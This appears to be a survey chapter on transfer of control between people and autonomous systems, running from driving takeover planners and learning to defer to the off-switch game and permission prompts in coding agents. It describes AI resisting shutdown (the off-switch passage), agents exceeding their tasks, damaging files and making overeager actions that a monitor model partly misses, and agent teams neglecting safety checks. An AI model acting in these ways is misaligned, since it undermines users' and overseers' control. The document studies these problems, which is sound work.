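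*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) describes a strong system for a car that can drive itself only on well-mapped roads. Wray's doctoral thesis, *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019), gives the full model. One planner chooses the route and decides whether the driver or the car should drive each road. A second planner works out each takeover, second by second. Planning the whole trip in that much detail would have multiplied the number of states for the smallest test map by 387, to about 76,000.

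The takeover planner uses a POMDP in which the driver's attention is the hidden part of the state. Sensors such as an eye tracker give noisy evidence of that attention. At each step the car can send a message, send nothing, or stop requesting a takeover and pull over. The messages have different penalties, because a continuous alarm gets attention but annoys people.

An invented example shows why a car's takeover requests should become more insistent. The car has time for two messages and must pull over if the driver responds to neither. Pulling over carries a penalty of 20, an alarm 4 and a chime 1. An attentive driver takes over after a chime 90 percent of the time and after an alarm 95 percent of the time, compared with 20 and 80 percent for a distracted driver. The car starts with a 70 percent belief that the driver is attentive. If the driver does not respond to a chime, the probability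 of distraction rises from 30 to 77 percent, and an alarm becomes worth its larger penalty. A chime followed by an alarm has an expected total penalty of 3.3, compared with 4.7 for two alarms and 5.3 for two chimes.

With this plan, the vehicle still ends up stopped at the roadside 5 percent of the time. The route planner accounts for such probabilities. If a stop adds ten minutes to the trip, a route that needs this takeover takes about half a minute longer on average than its driving time alone.

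Wray proves that the car never ends up driving on a road it cannot handle. Pulling over early carries a large penalty, so the car keeps trying to reach the driver. In the last second, pulling over carries no penalty, while any other action carries one and risks the large penalty for failure, so the best policy always pulls over then. The proof works for any estimate of the driver's attention, so a poor estimate leads to unnecessary stops but not to unsafe ones. The proof assumes that the car can always pull over immediately, which is untrue in a tunnel or on a narrow bridge.

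The plan resembles eDeA, the strategy in which an office proxy asks, postpones, asks again and finally decides, but it differs in several ways.

| | eDeA for a meeting | Takeover plan for a car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control during the wait | The user holds the decision | The car keeps driving until the driver takes over |
| Knowledge of the person | A location reading, treated as correct | A belief about her attention, updated from noisy sensors |
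| Asking | One question at a time | A choice of messages at every step |
| Time limit | Set by the agent from the wait cost | Set by the distance to a road the car can't drive |
| Buying time (D) | Postpone the meeting | Pull over |
| If she never responds | The agent decides | The car stays parked |

In strategy notation, the car follows eDe. Once it has stopped, only the driver can restart the trip. Waiting indefinitely scored very poorly for meetings, but it is acceptable here because a parked car is safe and the model doesn't include colleagues waiting at the destination.

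Wray tested the planner on road data from ten cities, with 100 trials in each. A person driving alone always reached the destination. The car alone could reach it in only three cities, because trips in the others required roads it could not drive. Together they always arrived, and on roads the car could drive, it drove itself between zero percent of the time in Seattle and 95 percent in Boston. The pair's average trip times for the ten cities added up to 8 percent more than those of the person alone. In Chicago the pair took 142 seconds instead of 99. The published cost function does not explain the slower trips, because it counts only travel time and uses the preference for automatic driving only to break ties. A planner that minimised this cost would never choose a slower trip, so the experiments presumably gave automatic driving some extra weight.

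These results come from simulated trips. The group also connected a real car to a driving simulator, and the system asked a person to take over while they were reading. But Wray left experiments with drivers to future work.

### Learning how much autonomy a person will allow

Wray's model specifies in advance which roads the car can handle. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) instead had the system learn from a supervisor's reactions how much autonomy to use in each situation. They defined four levels. At level 0 the person performs the action. At level 1 the system asks for approval before acting. At level 2 it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at level 3 it acts unsupervised.

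The system estimates how likely the person is to approve, disapprove or override, and chooses the level with the lowest expected loss, including her effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approval is a loss of 3 to her, while watching is a loss of 1 plus 10 for each override. Watching is then better only if she overrides less than 20 percent of the time, so a system permitted to use level 2 may still do better by asking.

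A separate profile lists the levels allowed for each action in each situation, and the planner may use only those. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), a follow-up, keeps this rule. The system must get the person's permission before trying a new level, a procedure Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. The person's silence therefore never adds to the system's authority, whereas it did for Friday under the five-minute limit.

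Basich and colleagues prove that the system eventually settles on the optimal level of autonomy in every situation if it keeps encountering all of them, its human supervisor's responses follow a fixed pattern, and she is willing to allow each level leading to the optimal one. The optimal level depends on what she will accept, so a supervisor who underrates the system keeps it below its real ability. The system may also lack the information that explains her answers. In one of their examples, a robot can push doors open but not pull them. If it can't tell the two kinds of door apart, her correct answers appear random, and it ends up with little autonomy at every door.

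They ran three experiments in simulation and averaged each over ten trials. In the first, a delivery robot repeated one trip across a campus with crossings and doors. It asked for approval for 46 percent of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150, after about 275 feedback signals, it did 88 percent of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to the person. It had then found the best level of autonomy in nearly all the states it could still reach, but in only about 90 percent of all states, because it no longer visited the others. When the trips varied at random, it came close to the best level everywhere by episode 450, after about 375 signals.

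In the third experiment, a car had to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. It reached the best level in almost 90 percent of states with fewer than 60 signals. The designers let it ask for approval before it entered the lane but not after, because it could no longer safely stop and wait for an answer. The model doesn't penalize waiting, so they had to add this restriction by hand. Basich and colleagues deliberately left out the process of transferring control, including slow responses. The supervisor was also simulated, so the results show that the system can learn what a consistent supervisor allows, but not that a real supervisor's permissions would be safe.

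### Learning to defer

A competence-aware system learns what a person will permit and treats that person's judgement as the standard. In learning to defer, the program trains on past cases with known correct answers, so it can also learn where the person tends to be wrong.

Earlier methods, known as rejection learning, let a program pass on a case for a fixed penalty, so it passed whenever it was unsure enough, regardless of who would decide instead. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the expected error of the person who receives the case. The two methods are equivalent if that person is equally reliable on every case. In one of the paper's examples, a program is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at it, the program should decide despite its doubts.

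Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the loss for the whole system as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ].

Here x is the case, y the right answer, h(x) the program's answer and m the expert's. The function r(x) is 1 if the program defers and 0 if it doesn't, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces is true. Each case adds 1 to the loss if the program answers it wrongly, or if the program defers and the expert answers it wrongly. The loss is smallest if the program defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the program's best answer.

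The next table applies the rule to invented figures for a program that reads skin images.

| Kind of image | Share of cases | Program right | Doctor right | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 60% | 95% | 90% | Program |
| Rare type | 20% | 60% | 55% | Program |
| Blurred | 20% | 70% | 90% | Doctor |

The program and the doctor are each right in 83 percent of cases when working alone. Together, using the rule, they are right in 87 percent. If the program instead passed the doctor every case in which its confidence was below 75 percent, it would also hand over the rare type, and the total would be 86 percent.

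A program can't minimise this loss directly, because the loss jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer. Training raises the program's score for the right answer, and also its score for "defer" if the expert got that case right. They prove that the ideal scores are the chance that each answer is right and, for "defer", the chance that the expert is right, all divided by one plus the expert's chance. For example, if a blurred image has two possible answers with chances of 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert has a 0.9 chance of being right, dividing by 1.9 gives scores of 0.37 and 0.16 for the answers and 0.47 for "defer", so the program defers.

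Joint training also lets the program concentrate on cases that the expert handles badly. In 200 simulated trials where the expert was good at one of two groups and the program was too simple to learn both, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the program without regard to the expert and then comparing their confidence.

Mozannar and Sontag also tested photographs in ten categories with a simulated annotator, whose answers they drew from labels that 50 people had given each picture. The annotator alone was right 95.2 percent of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3 percent and consulted the annotator on 48 percent of the pictures, while the method that compared confidence reached 95.1 percent and consulted the annotator on 21 percent. The joint system therefore asked more than twice as many questions to gain 1.2 points, and the loss function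 did not penalize them. Mozannar and Sontag note that a penalty per question is easy to add. With a penalty of 0.25 in the skin example, the program would keep the blurred images, because the doctor's advantage there is only 0.2.

Handing cases to a person can also make decisions less fair. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the program alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups, but 0.45 for a system that chose between the two by confidence. Their own method did not reduce the gap significantly. Madras and colleagues got better fairness results in simulations where a program could learn to defer less often on the groups that its decision-maker treated unfairly.

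The loss function leaves out most of what made Friday's decisions hard. It treats the expert's answer as immediate and certain. If the doctor answers only 60 percent of the questions about blurred images in time, and an unanswered case counts as a mistake, deferring gives the right answer 54 percent of the time, and the program would do better to decide itself. If the program decides whenever the doctor doesn't answer, 82 percent of the answers are right, before subtracting anything for the delay. This is the strategy eA, and the loss function has no term for it. The loss function also treats each case separately, so it leaves out the possibility that one question slows down the answers to others or that other people are waiting.

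Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), researchers have extended the method to several experts, numerical predictions and whole populations of experts. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025, cited in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, 2026) deals with missing expert annotations and the distribution of work. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) no longer assumes a fixed set of experts. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) still describes transfer-of-control strategies as the rules that account for delays and coordination costs.

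### The off-switch game

Learning to defer requires past cases with known answers. If the question is what a person wants, she may be the only source of the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot that depends on her for that answer would let her switch it off. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist.

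In the game, the robot is considering an action but doesn't know for certain its value U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. She knows U and, if she is rational, allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Proposing therefore has an expected value equal to the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

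The proxy in the first office example, which was 70 percent sure that its user was coming, was playing this game. Its incentive to defer is 6, the value of asking (7) minus the value of acting (1), and comes entirely from the bad announcements that she would stop.

The result depends on her choice being informative about U. If she pressed the switch at random, proposing the action could never beat the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also study a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The table makes the simpler assumption that she is equally likely to err about good and bad actions, and it keeps the office example's values of 10 for a good action and −20 for a bad one.

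| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot should act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

As the robot becomes more confident, it has less reason to defer to a person who sometimes errs, which is sensible if the confidence is justified. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure when it should be 70 percent sure, and the person errs 10 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 8.9, so it acts. At 70 percent, acting is worth only 1 and asking is worth 5.7, so it should have asked. The robot therefore fails to defer when it is wrongly confident, which is when the person most needs the switch.

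*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot may hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Even a perfectly rational person can choose badly if she lacks information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who see only part of the situation.

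The original game does not model time, and the person always responds. If she answered only 60 percent of the proxy's questions, the proxy's designer would have to decide how to treat silence. Treating silence as permission makes asking worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6, and treating it as refusal makes asking worth 4.2. Treating it as permission scores higher here, but lets the proxy act unchecked whenever she is away.

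## Agents built on language models, 2025 and 2026

Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, runs on Claude, a language model, which is a program that generates text and code. An agent built on such a model can also use tools to edit files, run commands, search the web or send messages. Under its original settings, Claude Code asks for approval before every file change and command, then waits for the answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that this keeps users from starting a large task and walking away. In the 2002 notation, this strategy is written e, which means that the agent asks and waits without limit.

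People also share control with these agents in other ways. An agent may propose a plan for the user to edit, ask a question when its instructions are unclear, or work unattended and leave the result for review. A coordinator agent may divide a task among other agents, some of which never interact with a person.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code users approve nearly every command the agent asks to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Most commands are harmless, so these figures don't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts.

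Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no project to protect, which probably made them less careful than developers would be. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been hasty from the start. But even if developers refused dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half.

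This changes the value of a prompt. Suppose that one command in 500 is dangerous, that running it loses 1,000 units of utility, and that reading a prompt uses up 0.2 units. A user who always noticed the danger would save an average of 2 units per prompt. With a 17 percent chance of noticing, the average saving is 0.34, which still exceeds the 0.2 lost by reading. At 5 percent it is 0.1, so the prompt is no longer worth showing. If earlier prompts cause the decline in noticing, each needless prompt also lowers the value of later ones, much as each aircraft's question delayed all the others in the example of the busy operator.

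Many users turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow any Python program, which in effect allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Command-line users mostly wrote rules to give their agents more freedom, whereas *Electric Elves* users wrote constraints mainly to restrict their Fridays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed all actions in advance. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script does.

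Users examine plans more closely, rejecting 39 percent of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan combines many decisions into one question, and the user knows better than the agent what she wants. She may have no such advantage in judging whether a long command is safe. In the 2002 model, the gain from asking depends on the difference in decision quality between the user and the agent.

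In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers. In this mode, a second model checks commands and other risky actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's project. The second model blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6 percent. The model did worse on 52 overeager actions collected from real sessions at Anthropic, missing 17 percent. Anthropic, which sells the product, reported all of these figures.

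In auto mode, Claude Code still hands control back after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and resumes asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the process ends, much as Wray's car pulls over when the driver doesn't respond.

Neither arrangement deals fully with an agent that does more than its user wanted. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but still went beyond the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi would call this over-help, and a rule about which commands may run can't detect it.

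### How users supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work.

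Anthropic interprets the pattern as growing trust combined with a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. But participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is enough time for such habits to form.

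The rise in interruptions only partly supports Anthropic's interpretation. Both trends are averages, so the people who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt. Users with 750 sessions may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reasons for stopping have little to do with danger.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
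| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

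Claude itself classified these reasons in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked questions more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that Claude has some ability to recognise its own uncertainty, but the study counted the questions and did not assess whether they were necessary or well timed.

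Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so a user who has to answer a question is often still at the screen. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A user quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 pm, and it worked until 5 am and produced three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that take effect only when someone accepts them.

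### Whether to ask, and when

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents a rule for deciding which questions are worth asking, using the kind of comparison Horvitz made for LookOut. The agent weighs how much an answer would improve its expected utility against the mental effort the question demands of the user. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, by up to 1.36 utility points when questions demanded a lot of effort.

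As with LookOut's utilities, nobody knows the right value to put on a user's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore reports task success and demand on the user's attention separately, then calculates how highly a user would have to value her attention to prefer the agent that asks less. Its measure of demand also adds a larger penalty for low-value questions. The penalty is 0.2 for a question that scores 8 out of 10 for value and 0.8 for one that scores 2.

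Training can make agents ask more often when they should. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions before answering. Its decision whether to ask was correct for 83.95 percent of all instructions, vague and clear. But agents can't ask about missing information they haven't noticed. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) tested three programming agents on how much of the information needed before coding they covered. They were most reliable on what the user intended. Claude Code covered 54.2 percent of the information about how the code was structured, and OpenAI's Codex covered 42.0 percent.

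In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of answers by taking 84 tasks with a piece of information removed and supplying it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the expected number of actions. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment measured the value of an answer separately from the ability to request one. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds on a set of short tool-using tasks.

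| When the agent gets the missing information | Goal was missing | Input data was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "after 10 percent" means after the first action or two, and an agent has to learn the goal almost immediately. Gulati and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. A late answer about the goal made almost no difference, and on a set of code-repair tasks, an answer about constraints still helped after 90 percent of the work.

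In the same study, three models from late 2025 decided for themselves when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the timing results carry over to these tasks, the questions about goals came much too late. Newer models may behave differently.

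An answer therefore becomes less useful as the agent works, whereas Friday's user could judge better as the meeting approached. Friday also could do nothing useful while it waited, but a coding agent can continue with a guess. Suppose a task takes two hours, the user is away for one, and the agent has a 70 percent chance of guessing the goal correctly. If the agent waits, it finishes after three hours. It could instead ask, work on its guess in the meantime, and start over if the answer shows the guess was wrong. It would then finish after 2.3 hours on average and never later than three. This holds only if the agent does start over, and the low success rates after late answers suggest that agents may instead patch work they should throw away.

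### A person on the team

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, combines several of these ways of sharing control in one program that browses the web, writes code and handles files. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinating agent that drafts a plan, which the user must accept or edit before work begins. The coordinator then assigns steps to specialist agents. It treats the user as another member of the team and can assign them a step when the agents are stuck. The developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The program asks the user before taking an action that is always irreversible, takes those that are never irreversible without asking, and has a language model judge the rest.

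The coordinator decides when to turn to the user from a short written description of her, which tells it to try the other agents first. Mozannar, who had earlier worked on learning to defer, and his colleagues note that nobody has a record of the right moments to interrupt, so learning to defer has no examples to train on here.

Working alone, Magentic-UI correctly answered 30.3 percent of 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research and browsing tasks. It answered 51.9 percent correctly when a second language model played the user, with access to notes on how a person had solved each question. Magentic-UI asked this simulated user for help in only 10 percent of tasks.

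Those help requests occurred in too few tasks to account for the whole gain of 21.6 points. The simulated user also commented on plans, and it gave the final answer in the 18 percent of tasks where Magentic-UI produced none. It had read notes that often contained the solution. The result shows that a well-informed partner helps, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent chose when to ask. The simulated user always replied, so the test didn't measure the harm done by waiting.

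In a separate study, 12 people each ran three tasks at once during an hour-long session. They wanted to approve payments, but half thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. Several wanted more questions at the start of a vague task, and two preferred to get all the questions in one interruption.

When one person supervises several agents, the timing of a question also depends on the other agents. Wang and colleagues, who cite the 2002 article, let an agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the missing answer and withdraw its question if it finds the answer itself. An agent with such work to do may do better to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits. Suppose two periods of this work remain and the person is available half the time. An agent that finishes the work before asking needs four periods on average, while one that asks at the start needs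 2.5.

Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks questions by looking at each task separately can always choose the best question to answer next. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 0.07 percent above the optimum and 18 to 31 percent below the costs of three common rules. The method assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know how likely they are to find information themselves.

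### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by what is left for the user to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this approach with scales based on the agent's role or on how well it performs.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides, with the agent helping on request |
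| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and direction while the agent plans and works |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only to remove obstacles, supply credentials or sign off important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can still be designed to consult its user before every action. They propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, so that developers know what to expect when they combine agents.

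Their proposed test fits this argument badly. It starts an agent with as little human help as possible, adds help until the agent passes, and assigns a level based on how much it needed. A more capable agent would need less help and receive a higher level, even if its designers had built it to consult people constantly.

The levels also describe a whole agent, but in a single Claude Code session a user may edit a plan, choose between approaches, approve a series of actions and interrupt the agent, which together cover levels 2 to 4. And the scale doesn't measure how attentive the user is. A user who approves whatever appears is classed as an approver but is in practice an observer. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent approvals from becoming a formality.

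### Responsibility in teams of agents

In many current systems a coordinator divides a task among agents that each see only their own part. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared such teams with a single agent running on the same model. In one task the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between catching cases and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

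The team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one module. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models and at most 5 with two less capable ones. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Results on one task would therefore not have predicted results on the other.

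Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Averaged over the models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than the team's, but only 4 points more after adjusting for these three behaviours.

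That calculation suggests that the behaviour affected the score but doesn't prove it, since something else could have affected both. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had turned out, although it had to quote evidence for every judgement. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The changes to the teams are stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned them.

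Most of the changes didn't reliably close the gap. These included letting the agents talk in a group chat, having them review one another's code with or without a focus on safety, letting them report concerns to the manager, and telling them that everyone was responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. These two measures seem to work differently, since the lead restored testing and fixing while the document mainly made the agents more cautious.

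Friday's teamwork model, STEAM, required every role to have an owner. In the sepsis team, each module had an owner, but nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole program until the manager appointed someone. Requiring programmers to report problems to the manager didn't reliably help, perhaps because someone has to notice a problem before reporting it. A remedy similar to appointing an owner worked in a separate test in which agents wrote consulting proposals. All the teams ran on Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

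### One agent for each user

Electric Elves gave each person a proxy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared that arrangement with a single coordinator that received everyone's requests. It used 77 scenarios in which several users depended on one shared resource, and scored the result for the group. The table gives the scores of two Claude models when the agents could message one another.

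| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: one agent per user | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: one agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight computing budget (% of best possible value) | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code before a release (% of best possible value) | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar (% of urgent patients placed, with displaced patients rebooked) | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

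In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user had a specific request. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the group orders, the request had nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent committed before the message had entered its working context. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they were simply rerun. Letting only one lead agent check out made little difference.

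The clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. In the 2002 terminology this is a D action, like postponing a meeting, and the agents avoided it. When Opus 5 agents missed a patient's deadline, they had usually booked that patient for a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment. When the Opus 5 team was told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, it placed 95 percent of patients, more than the coordinator did without those instructions.

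This doesn't show that the Elves should have used a single Friday for everyone. The Fridays shared a teamwork model and a reward function that counted everyone's time, while these agents began with only their own user's request. A coordinator also has to see every user's reasons, including medical ones. The clinic result suggests that separate agents can do as well as a coordinator if someone writes a clear procedure for them to share.

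### What agents use from the 2002 model

Reversible actions play a larger role now than in the 2002 model, in which an agent couldn't make provisional decisions. Claude Code edits files inside a project without asking because version control stores earlier versions and lets the user review the changes. Pull requests let the user review a whole night's work in the same way. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool uses, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, so agents can do most of their work this way.

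Anthropic's "hard deny" rules, which forbid an action in auto mode even if the user asks for it, resemble the forbidding constraints that Elves users could set. But Anthropic's rules apply to individual actions, while the Elves' algorithm also kept Friday out of any state that might later force it to violate a constraint.

Most of these agents have no timeout on the user's reply. As their makers describe them, neither Magentic-UI's plan approval nor Claude Code's permission prompt lets the agent decide after a set time. Claude Code's limits are based on the number of blocked actions rather than on time. Having no timeout is reasonable for much of the work. If an agent can undo a wrong guess, it needn't wait, and if a mistake would be permanent and nobody else is waiting, the agent can wait overnight. A timeout matters when a mistake would be hard to undo and the delay does harm, as with the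 3 pm meeting or a code release with a fixed deadline.

Research such as Wang and colleagues' model explicitly accounts for what is lost by waiting, but the products rely on the agent to infer urgency from what the user writes. This can lead to poor prioritization, as in the merge queue in *Worse Together*, where separate agents merged only 19 to 49 percent of pairs of changes in the right order of value, against at least 97 percent for the coordinator. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents the release manager's priorities and a lead that dropped the last change, teams on both Claude models reached 97 percent of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities alone.
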